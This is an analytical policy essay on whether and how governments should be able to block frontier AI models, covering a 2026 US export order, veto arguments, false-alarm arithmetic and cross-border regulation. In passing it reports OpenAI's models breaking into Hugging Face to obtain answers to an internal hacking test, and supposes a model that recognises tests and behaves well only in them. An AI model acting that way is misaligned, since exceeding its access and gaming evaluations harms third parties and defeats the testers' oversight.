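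No court ruled on the order. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its two-week-old lawsuit after the government withdrew the order. BIS could send a similar letter at any time, and a developer would have no ruling to rely on.

### Which power this was

The order formally restricted whom Anthropic could serve, but it amounted to a suspension only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Under the same order, a company with reliable nationality checks could have kept serving Americans and cut off only foreigners, including those in allied countries. The order's severity therefore depended on Anthropic's customer records, which the Commerce Department did not control and may not have considered.

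Anthropic called the export order a recall, but Lutnick had imposed it "until further notice" and it ended within three weeks. It was not a veto on release either, because the model had already been on sale for three days and the government had tested it beforehand. From 26 June the government chose which organisations could use Mythos 5, which was closer to a system of prior approval. On the same day, Fortune (2026) reports, OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. OpenAI had received a request rather than an order, but the effect on companies outside the approved group was much the same.

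### What a statute would have changed

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also thinks Congress would have to set standards and a procedure if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off.

A duty to give notice might have mattered least, because by Sacks's account Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem or withdraw the model and refused. According to Reuters, the administration first contacted the company on the Friday of the order, so the chance may have lasted only hours. But if the danger had been real, a long notice period would have given attackers time to exploit the problem. The immediate temporary order that Mowshowitz wants, followed by a quick court challenge, would avoid that delay.

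A rule on evidence would probably have changed more, such as one requiring officials to show that a jailbreak gave attackers something they could not get from models already on sale. Anthropic checked Amazon's report against other models on the first evening, so the two sides could have argued about that comparison within days. Under the imminent-catastrophe test in Anthropic's draft bill, the order would almost certainly have failed.

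A right of appeal would have let Anthropic put its case to a judge without first proving that the whole order exceeded the department's powers. Anthropic might still have preferred to negotiate, because it had filed confidentially to go public, was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and needed its best model back quickly. An appeal would help a developer in that position only if the court could rule within days.

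## Should a state be able to stop a model?

The June export order showed that the American government can take a model off the market without a law written for that purpose. Whether a state should have such a power at all depends on an argument with five premises:

1. The release of some models could do enormous harm to people who had no part in the deal between developer and customer.
2. Inspection and assessment can identify these models before release.
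3. Stopping the release prevents the harm.
4. Delaying good models, and blocking some by mistake, costs less than the harm prevented.
5. The state will use the power for this purpose only.

A permanent ban is justified only if all five hold fairly firmly. A delay of a month or two does less damage if officials are wrong, so weaker evidence can justify it.

### People outside the bargain

A bank that buys access to Heron, the imaginary hacking model, can weigh the risk against the price. A patient in a hospital that criminals attack with Heron has no such choice, and neither the bank nor the developer has much reason to weigh the risk to her. Governments regulate aircraft and medicines partly for this reason. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a system modelled on the US aviation regulator. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: hacking,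 biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

Opponents answer that nobody has yet seen harm on this scale and that the industry has given false warnings before. The Blaze Media opinion column *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) recalls that in 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that now looks primitive, for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that every major new technology prompts calls for central control in the name of safety. President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With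 doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The GPT-2 warning was about a flood of bad text, so it is poor evidence about models that break into computers. OpenAI's models did break into Hugging Face in July, which shows that models can carry out the kind of act the scenarios describe. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog, thezvi, that the break-in would not have met the usual American threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The scale of the harm is still a matter of forecast. The premise requires only a real possibility of great harm, and there is good evidence of that possibility for hacking.

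### Knowing which models are dangerous

Economists in the tradition of Friedrich Hayek argue that regulators rarely have the information to make complicated trade-offs well. Amodei takes this argument seriously and says Anthropic ran into the problem with its own safety policy. He writes that when the company fixes a list of safety requirements in advance, items that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list.

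Proposals for new laws have the same problem. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes line by line through a blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published in June. Two of the blueprint's four areas of danger are loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and neither has an accepted measurement. Experts have not agreed on how to test even the dangers of hacking and of chemical and biological weapons. If the state vetoes a model because of a danger it cannot measure, it is relying on little more than an official's opinion.

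One reply is to limit the veto to dangers that testers can demonstrate, for example by having Heron try to break into a simulated hospital network. This makes the premise much easier to defend, but it leaves out loss of control, the danger that most worries many supporters of a veto.

Anthropic (2026) suggests another way in its *Advanced AI Framework*. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, or if the outside evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. Officials can check all of these conditions without predicting anything. Such a rule would also give developers a strong reason to give evaluators enough time and access. It would not let the agency stop a model that passed a thorough evaluation if the evaluation methods were ineffective.

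### Whether blocking a release prevents the harm

A veto on sales would not have applied in the Hugging Face case, because there was no release to block. Semafor reported that OpenAI's models attacked the company to get the answers to a hacking test that OpenAI was running internally.

Supporters have responded by proposing that the power apply earlier. Anthropic's draft bill would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Eight states that are suing OpenAI have gone further and asked a court to stop it testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. But testing is also how a developer finds out that a model is dangerous, so a sensible order would have to allow tests in a sealed environment and forbid all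 others.

A veto over an open model works only before publication and only on a developer within the state's reach. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes the fullest case against relying on such controls. The treaty system for nuclear weapons was expensive, but it could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and the essay estimates that widely available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. To keep a capability from spreading for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps ordinary API access, then perhaps the movement of researchers. Supporters of a veto ought to say in advance which of these restrictions they would accept.

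A foreign developer could also release an equivalent of Heron a few months after officials blocked the original. For most models, then, a veto postpones the harm, and its value depends on how people use the delay. Hospitals, for example, can repair their software in six months if somebody tells them what to repair. AI as Normal Technology accepts that government testing before release, which it ranks as a fairly mild intervention, could give defenders time to prepare if done well.

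### The price of false alarms

If dangerous models are rare, most of the models that even a good test stops will be harmless. As an invented example, suppose developers submit 1,000 models over several years, 10 of which would lead to a disaster. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, it will stop 9 dangerous models and 99 harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
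|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Passed | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Nine of the 108 flagged models are dangerous. A regulator that blocked every flagged model would be wrong 11 times out of 12, and the companies would have good reason to object.

Blocking a flagged model can still be worthwhile. Suppose that wrongly blocking a harmless model costs society €500 million, and that releasing a dangerous one costs €20 billion on average. If one in twelve flagged models is dangerous, blocking a flagged model saves, on average, one-twelfth of €20 billion, about €1.67 billion, and costs eleven-twelfths of €500 million, about €458 million. At that rate, blocking is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model would cost more than 11 times as much as wrongly blocking a harmless one, or €5.5 billion in this example.

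The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If a foreign model would soon do three-quarters of the same damage anyway, the saving from blocking would fall to about €417 million and blocking would no longer pay. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be 111 false alarms for each real one, and the disaster would have to cost more than €55.5 billion for blocking to pay. Nobody knows the true proportion of dangerous models, so this calculation can't be done with real figures.

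A second examination helps a great deal. Suppose officials hold each flagged model while another team tests it by different but equally accurate methods, at a cost of €50 million in delay per model. About 8 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones would fail both tests, so nearly half of the final blocks would be correct. The cost of delaying or blocking harmless models would fall from €49.5 billion to €9.9 billion. On average the second team would also clear 0.9 of a dangerous model, at a cost of €18 billion, so the two-step procedure would save €21.6 billion overall. Blocking at the first alarm would be better only if a disaster cost more than €44 billion. The gain depends on the two teams making independent mistakes, and a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them might pass both.

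The calculation leaves out the effect on competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposal would revive the accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Large companies can absorb the cost of testing more easily than small ones. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That exempts small companies, but Khan points out that such tests and audits are still a financial barrier for a start-up that is about to reach the frontier. Public money for the tests would remove part of that barrier.

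### What else officials might do with the power

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, complained that companies had a growing list of duties but nobody had defined the government's powers over them. No statute sets criteria for withdrawing a model, and officials need not publish their reasons. Emil Michael, vice-chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato fears that this administration or a later one could attack free speech in the name of safety by punishing a company for a model it considered "too woke" or accused of spreading misinformation.

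Cato overstates one point when it says that a company cannot go to court. Anthropic has challenged the Pentagon's designations and won one of the two cases, and a customer sued over the June order. But export law excludes most of the usual grounds for a lawsuit, so the overstatement matters little in practice.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. It cites the June export order and then the limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned in June that voluntary frameworks tend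 to become expected practice once most companies join.

This account covers one company and one model, and OpenAI was legally free to refuse. The sequence of events still supports the charge fairly well, because a developer that had just watched Anthropic lose its best product would be unlikely to treat a request as optional. The Center also describes a hypothetical in which officials give the Republican Party, but not the Democrats, early access to a new model before an election. As long as the framework is unpublished, outsiders could not tell if this happened.

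Neither organisation concludes that the government should have no power. Cato considers limits on the government's role as urgent as guardrails for the companies. The Center thinks Congress may have to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to override the president's decision. Their objections apply most strongly to the unwritten power that already exists, and rejecting a statute would leave that power in place.

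AI as Normal Technology calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order did all three. A veto enacted by Congress, with criteria and a right of appeal, would do only the first two, so it would need less justification.

Anthropic's framework would let the agency act only on listed violations, require it to treat equally capable models alike, and subject its decisions to quick court review. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should have free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. The US Supreme Court set a precedent in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and carry the burden of proof.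 Similar rules for models would stop an official from blocking a model by failing to decide. A statute would also have to limit export controls, which a president could otherwise use instead.

### Disclosure, liability, courts and resilience

Disclosure has the widest support of the alternatives to a veto. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, as saying that large developers and safety advocates already back disclosure and outside audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign laws by the think tank CSIS, finds that modest state bills close to industry practice have passed while the most demanding have failed. Anthropic supported disclosure laws in 2025 because it thought the dangers were still too vague to regulate directly, and Amodei now thinks they are clear enough to go further.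 OpenAI's blueprint falls between disclosure and a veto. It would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline.

Every other kind of oversight relies on disclosure for evidence. But a company can report a serious danger, explain why it accepts the risk, and still release the model. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for binding government standards, arguing that voluntary openness goes only as far as companies allow.

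Liability leaves the decision to the developer but makes it pay for any harm that results. Alongside its blocking power, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The government doesn't have to predict the harm, and the developer, which knows the model best, has a reason to be careful. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, objects that a catastrophe is too big to pay for afterwards. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so a developer worth €50 billion that risks a €500 billion disaster bears at most a tenth of the loss. Liability therefore works much better for harm on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in than for an epidemic.

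Requiring a court order instead of an agency order answers Cato's complaint most directly. Anthropic's October draft is the main example, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that it represented the company's June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But the draft omits a faster provisional measure that the framework had left room for, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Hashim adds that the draft would never let the Commerce Department define what counts as a safe model, so a judge would have few agreed standards to apply.

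The last alternative is to make society harder to hurt. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences that work no matter who has the models. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and want it to become central. A RAND paper (2026) also makes resilience the main goal of AI policy, and defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. In practice this includes repairing software, monitoring disease and stockpiling medical supplies. These measures also protect people from open models, foreign models and attackers who use no AI, which a veto cannot do.

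ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to AI resilience, yet more than 50 experts could not agree on what the term means. Many of them were thinking of how a business recovers when its own software fails, so their disagreement matters less for public policy than it sounds. The bigger problem is that the most important defences take years to build and cannot be set up in a crisis, as Anthropic's framework notes. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. A power to delay models briefly would therefore complement a large defence programme, but would achieve little without one.

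### A model that helps both attackers and defenders

Suppose Heron finds security holes in hospital software better than any human expert. Hospitals could use it to repair their systems, and criminals could use it to break in. A complete block would deny it to hospitals, while criminals might have an equivalent within months. Vice President JD Vance made a similar complaint in September, saying that companies desperate for defensive tools were being refused them, according to Townhall's *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026).

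Immediate release to everyone is not much better, because a criminal needs only one security hole, while a hospital has to find and repair them all and test the repairs. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the US House of Representatives, the test is whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Heron might well pass, but the test compares release only with no release and leaves out the better option of giving Heron to hospitals first. If hospitals halve the number of unrepaired systems every 30 days, a head start of 60 days would leave a quarter of them exposed when criminals get access.

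Liability, at least as the SAFE AI Act proposes it, would help little here because a criminal's use of Heron to attack a hospital is not an unintended action by the model. Disclosure would warn the hospitals but would not give them the tool. A temporary limit on who may use the model would work best, and a short one is probably consistent even with AI as Normal Technology. It would let officials choose who gets access first, which is the power that the Center for American Progress fears, so the criteria and the list should be public.

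Biological risks call for a longer block. Amodei thinks severe ones may be much harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage. A hospital can install a software update overnight, but a new vaccine takes months at best to develop, make and distribute. If a model greatly helped people design both vaccines and pathogens, officials could reasonably restrict that ability to vetted laboratories for years.

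### When competent testers disagree

Suppose that, in the invented test, one team flags a model and another, equally accurate and working independently, clears it. The results cancel out, and the chance that the model is dangerous returns to 1%, where it was before testing. At that level, blocking the model is worthwhile only if a disaster would be more than 99 times as harmful as a mistaken block.

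Teams testing a model seldom work under the same conditions. One may have had the model without safeguards, or had three weeks instead of one. If one team shows Heron breaking into a hospital network, another team's failure to make it do so is weak evidence that it can't. The second team should try to repeat the demonstration, which would usually show within days whether Heron has the ability.

In the June dispute over Fable 5, both sides accepted that the bypass worked but disagreed about whether it gave attackers anything that other public models did not. Testing can settle this too, but the law has to specify whether the comparison counts. The FRONTIER Act's July text is unclear on this point. It excludes the risk from information that people can find elsewhere, unless the other source is itself a foundation model, so a developer could point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot.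 Yet it counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer would surely argue that help from a rival's chatbot is publicly available.

Testers sometimes agree on every result but disagree about how likely a disaster is, and further testing may not help. A temporary hold limits the damage from wrongly blocking a safe model or wrongly releasing a dangerous one. The model could stay off the market for 30 days, for example, while the teams exchange methods and repeat each other's tests. It would then go on sale unless officials persuaded a judge to extend the hold. Mowshowitz would object that this releases a dangerous model whenever the danger is real but hard to prove, and that some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. His objection is strong for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, so the developer should have to persuade the judge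 to allow its release. It is much weaker for a model whose worst plausible effect is a week of broken hospital computers, so officials should still have to justify extending the hold.

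## When several states claim power over one model

A developer that persuades one government to let its model go on sale may still have to persuade others. Each government's power depends on whether the developer is based in its country, sells there or only has users there.

### Home, market and dependent states

The home state is where the developer has its offices and staff. It can stop a closed model everywhere by ordering the company to switch it off, as the United States in effect did in June. A market state can only keep the model out of its own territory. If the European Commission ordered the withdrawal of Heron, the imaginary hacking model, hospitals in 27 countries would lose it but sales in Brazil would continue. A dependent state relies on foreign models but either has no law that applies to their developers or has too small a market for a threat of exclusion to matter.

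South Africa is a clear example of a dependent state. Its government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026, and Schwab and colleagues found no rule there aimed at general-purpose models. After the June order, Mondaq's *Government Restrictions On Access To AI* warned South African directors that they could breach their duty of care by ignoring their company's reliance on a single foreign-controlled AI provider. A company can prepare a substitute, but no South African regulator could restore its access to the original model.

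Even a home state's power over a model is limited. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that OpenAI's policy head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa told British MPs that the company does not always control its models when somebody else serves them. In those cases, the home state would also need authority over the cloud company.

Market states' rules may have little effect on users in other countries. Many companies rebuilt their data systems worldwide to comply with the EU's data-protection law because running two systems made no economic sense. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and write the fuller documentation only for Europe, an argument Schwab and colleagues discuss. European rules would therefore affect users elsewhere mainly when they require a change to the model itself, since a separate European version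 would be expensive.

China is both a home state and a market state. Since 2023 it has required companies to register many public generative AI services with its internet regulator before launch. This gives it a say over Chinese developers and in practice keeps most foreign models out. Britain is a dependent state that is unusually good at testing models.

### Washington asks to go first

In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Four days earlier the export order had cut off British users along with everyone else. Helping to test the models had given Britain no say in whether they stayed available.

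The testers then lost their early access to one model as well. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to some American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a September letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have the model. He said that no organisation outside the United States had it, and that AISI was in daily contact with developers, including Anthropic. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

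On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that it had followed this policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

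The companies could legally have refused the request. Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story, describes their choice as one between withholding models from AISI and displeasing Trump's White House. AISI's agreements with the companies were also voluntary, and the companies had more to fear from the US government than from the British government.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon and other new models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to models before release. The press called this a reversal of American policy. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits Narayan's lobbying for it, citing The Telegraph.

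The change may have been smaller than that. Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reports that Google said on 30 September it was already taking part in the American pre-release process with Argon. British tests announced twelve days later would fit a rule that American agencies get access first. Narayan did not name all the models, and The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Nothing he announced shows that AISI received Mythos 5.1, or that Washington gave up its priority.

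### What access is worth without leverage

Voluntary access has given Britain knowledge it could not otherwise have had. AISI's staff learn what new models can do in time to warn British organisations, and they develop skills that other governments want. In April, after AISI tested an earlier Mythos model, the technology secretary said many countries were keen to learn from AISI's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

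AISI's lack of power over developers may help it get access, because a company that shows it a weakness does not risk a British fine as a result. RUSI, the British defence think tank, observes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

But the same lack of power limits what AISI can do with its findings. OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs that they would act if AISI or the British intelligence agencies gave them convincing evidence that a model was dangerous. OpenAI said it could halt training or deployment, and Anthropic said it would withdraw the model. However, AISI needs access to the model to produce that evidence, and each company would decide whether the evidence was convincing.

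MPs have met the same limit. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's October report on how AI is speeding up research at the company. Anthropic declined because the redacted parts could help its competitors. Byrne asked again in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, requesting a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity justifies not publishing the material, but doesn't justify withholding it from a committee.

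Outsiders cannot easily tell when access lapses, either. When asked in January which companies had given AISI their latest models, Narayan said in a written answer that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing. This secrecy protects the relationship with developers, but it means Parliament may learn of a gap only from a leak.

Britain could gain leverage by making access a condition of sale. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A developer could respond by leaving the British market. British hospitals and banks would then lose the model, while criminals elsewhere might still obtain it. The alternative is to build models in Britain. The £1.6 billion the government has committed to AI firms and hardware would pay for perhaps two of the largest training runs expected by 2027, if it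 were spent on nothing else.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most countries are as dependent as Britain but have weaker institutions. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in 19 of them and the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites using the same list of terms. They classified each relevant provision under risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and monitoring, or the reporting of serious incidents. They also recorded where a complete search found nothing, and asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction. A language model proposed many of the classifications, and the researchers verified them.

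The survey covers 382 provisions in 101 laws, strategies, guidance documents and bills. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions on risk assessment, but only Korea, Brazil, the EU and Australia had put any of them into binding law. Sixteen also had provisions on evaluation, the survey's closest category to powers of access. Of the 136 evaluation provisions, 90 let the organisation test itself, and only six were binding.

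Two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in Korea's Framework Act. The paper is inconsistent about Korea, because its summary says no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers.

Powers to intervene are rarer still. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian institutes have no enforcement powers. If one of these states found that Heron was dangerous, it would have to ask someone else to intervene.

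The survey probably understates what some states could do. It excluded defence and national-security law, where governments often keep their strongest powers, and it recorded the text of rules, not how people treat them. The survey lists no binding law for Japan, yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

These states have power over the buyer. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases requires suppliers to pass tests before a system goes into use and again after a major model update. It binds only companies that sell to the Japanese government, but developers would find it harder to ignore several large economies asking for the same evidence. A small state could also send its incident records to the AI Office, which can demand documents from the developer and restrict the model in Europe. Schwab and colleagues warn that the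 better-resourced side tends to set the agenda in such partnerships.

### The arithmetic of several vetoes

If five states each examine every new model and each blocks one in ten, independently of the others, the probability that all five allow a given model is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Of 1,000 models, about 590 would be available in all five states, 328 would be missing from one, 73 from two and 9 from three or more.

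Users in each state would still have 900 models to choose from. An airline or bank that wanted the same model in all five states would have 590. If each state could stop a model everywhere, nobody could use 410 of the 1,000 models.

The 59% figure is correct only if the states decide independently. If all five relied on the same evidence and blocked the same models, 90% would be available everywhere. If each mainly distrusted its rivals' models, their lists might not overlap, and only 50% would be available everywhere.

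| How the five states decide | Available in all five |
|---|---|
| Each blocks a different tenth | 50% |
| Each decides independently | 59% |
| Half of each state's blocks are common to all, the rest independent | 72% |
| Three states adopt one state's decision, two decide independently | 73% |
| All adopt one state's decision | 90% |

Agreement among states that a model is safe is reassuring only if it rests on good evidence. Suppose five states each run a test that misses one dangerous model in ten. If the misses are independent and the states share their findings, a dangerous model has a one in 100,000 chance of passing all five tests. If the tests all miss the same models, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single test.

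The outcome also depends on which decisions the states recognise. If all five honoured any one state's refusal, 41% of models could not be sold in any of them. If one state's approval opened all five markets, a developer could go to the most lenient regulator, and almost every model would reach the market. Recognition therefore works best if the states agree in advance which of them will test a given model.

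Five 30-day reviews also take 150 days if states conduct them one after another, but only 30 if they run at the same time. Putting American agencies first starts such a queue. Widely available models may trail the frontier by only a few months, so a model could lose much of its lead while it waits.

### Sharing the tests

Mutual recognition would let one state accept another's assessment without repeating it, but states would first have to agree on what they are assessing. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Korea's threshold is 10^26, and a model must also be state of the art and pose a severe enough risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to have systemic risk in the EU but falls outside the Korean class. Most of the rules that Schwab and colleagues examined name a test but set no standard for passing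 it. The American threshold for covered models is classified, so an ally could not tell what an American approval meant. States could more easily accept each other's test results and still make their own decisions.

Joint testing needs less legal agreement and has already happened. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. The AI Security Institute announced closer work with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. These partnerships spare developers repeated requests and let a second team check surprising results. But they don't solve the problem of September, because the German and Australian institutes have no enforcement powers either, and an American request to hold back a model could shut out all of Washington's partners.

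Allies could ask for guaranteed access instead. Executive Order 14409 already lets the US government help choose the "trusted partners" that receive a covered model early, so Washington could give allied institutes a permanent place on that list, with a fixed date for access. American officials would object that each additional tester raises the risk of a leak, and that they need time to repair their own systems first. A fixed date would meet the second objection. But a president could cancel the promise as easily as make it, and Narayan has described the present arrangement only as a relationship built on trust.

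Companies can also make promises. RUSI cites Microsoft's pledge to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. This pledge would help European customers most if the court suspended the order while it heard the case. For a dependent state, the most reliable guarantee may be a copy of the model's weights. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, which no foreign government can switch off once Singapore has downloaded them. The drawback is that Singapore can test the models only after everyone else, including criminals, has them.

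The most ambitious proposal is an international inspectorate that would test models and visit data centres on behalf of many states. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called in September for "a single set of global principles and standards" and intends to make AI the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency. His proposal falls well short of inspection, yet Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". The only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, opened for signature in 2024 and does not cover the capabilities of general-purpose models. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but neither has the power to inspect.

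China's official position is more favourable to international institutions but no more open to inspection. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China supported a governance body under the UN and opposed "exclusive groups" that hinder other countries' AI development. That objection would apply to guaranteed access for America's allies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The action plan China published the same day concentrates on shared standards, infrastructure and help for developing countries, and does not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese models.

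An inspectorate would need the consent of the two states where nearly all frontier developers are based, and those states have the least to gain from it. They would also have to trust the methods for checking a rival's data centres, but engineers have not yet built most of these methods or tested them against attack. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that such cooperation will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

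A shared body could test models and report the results to every member, but leave each state to decide whether to block them. This would require less of Washington and Beijing than a body with a veto. By the calculation above, it would remove the disagreements that come from separate tests. Each state could still block a model for its own reasons, and the home state could still switch it off for everyone.
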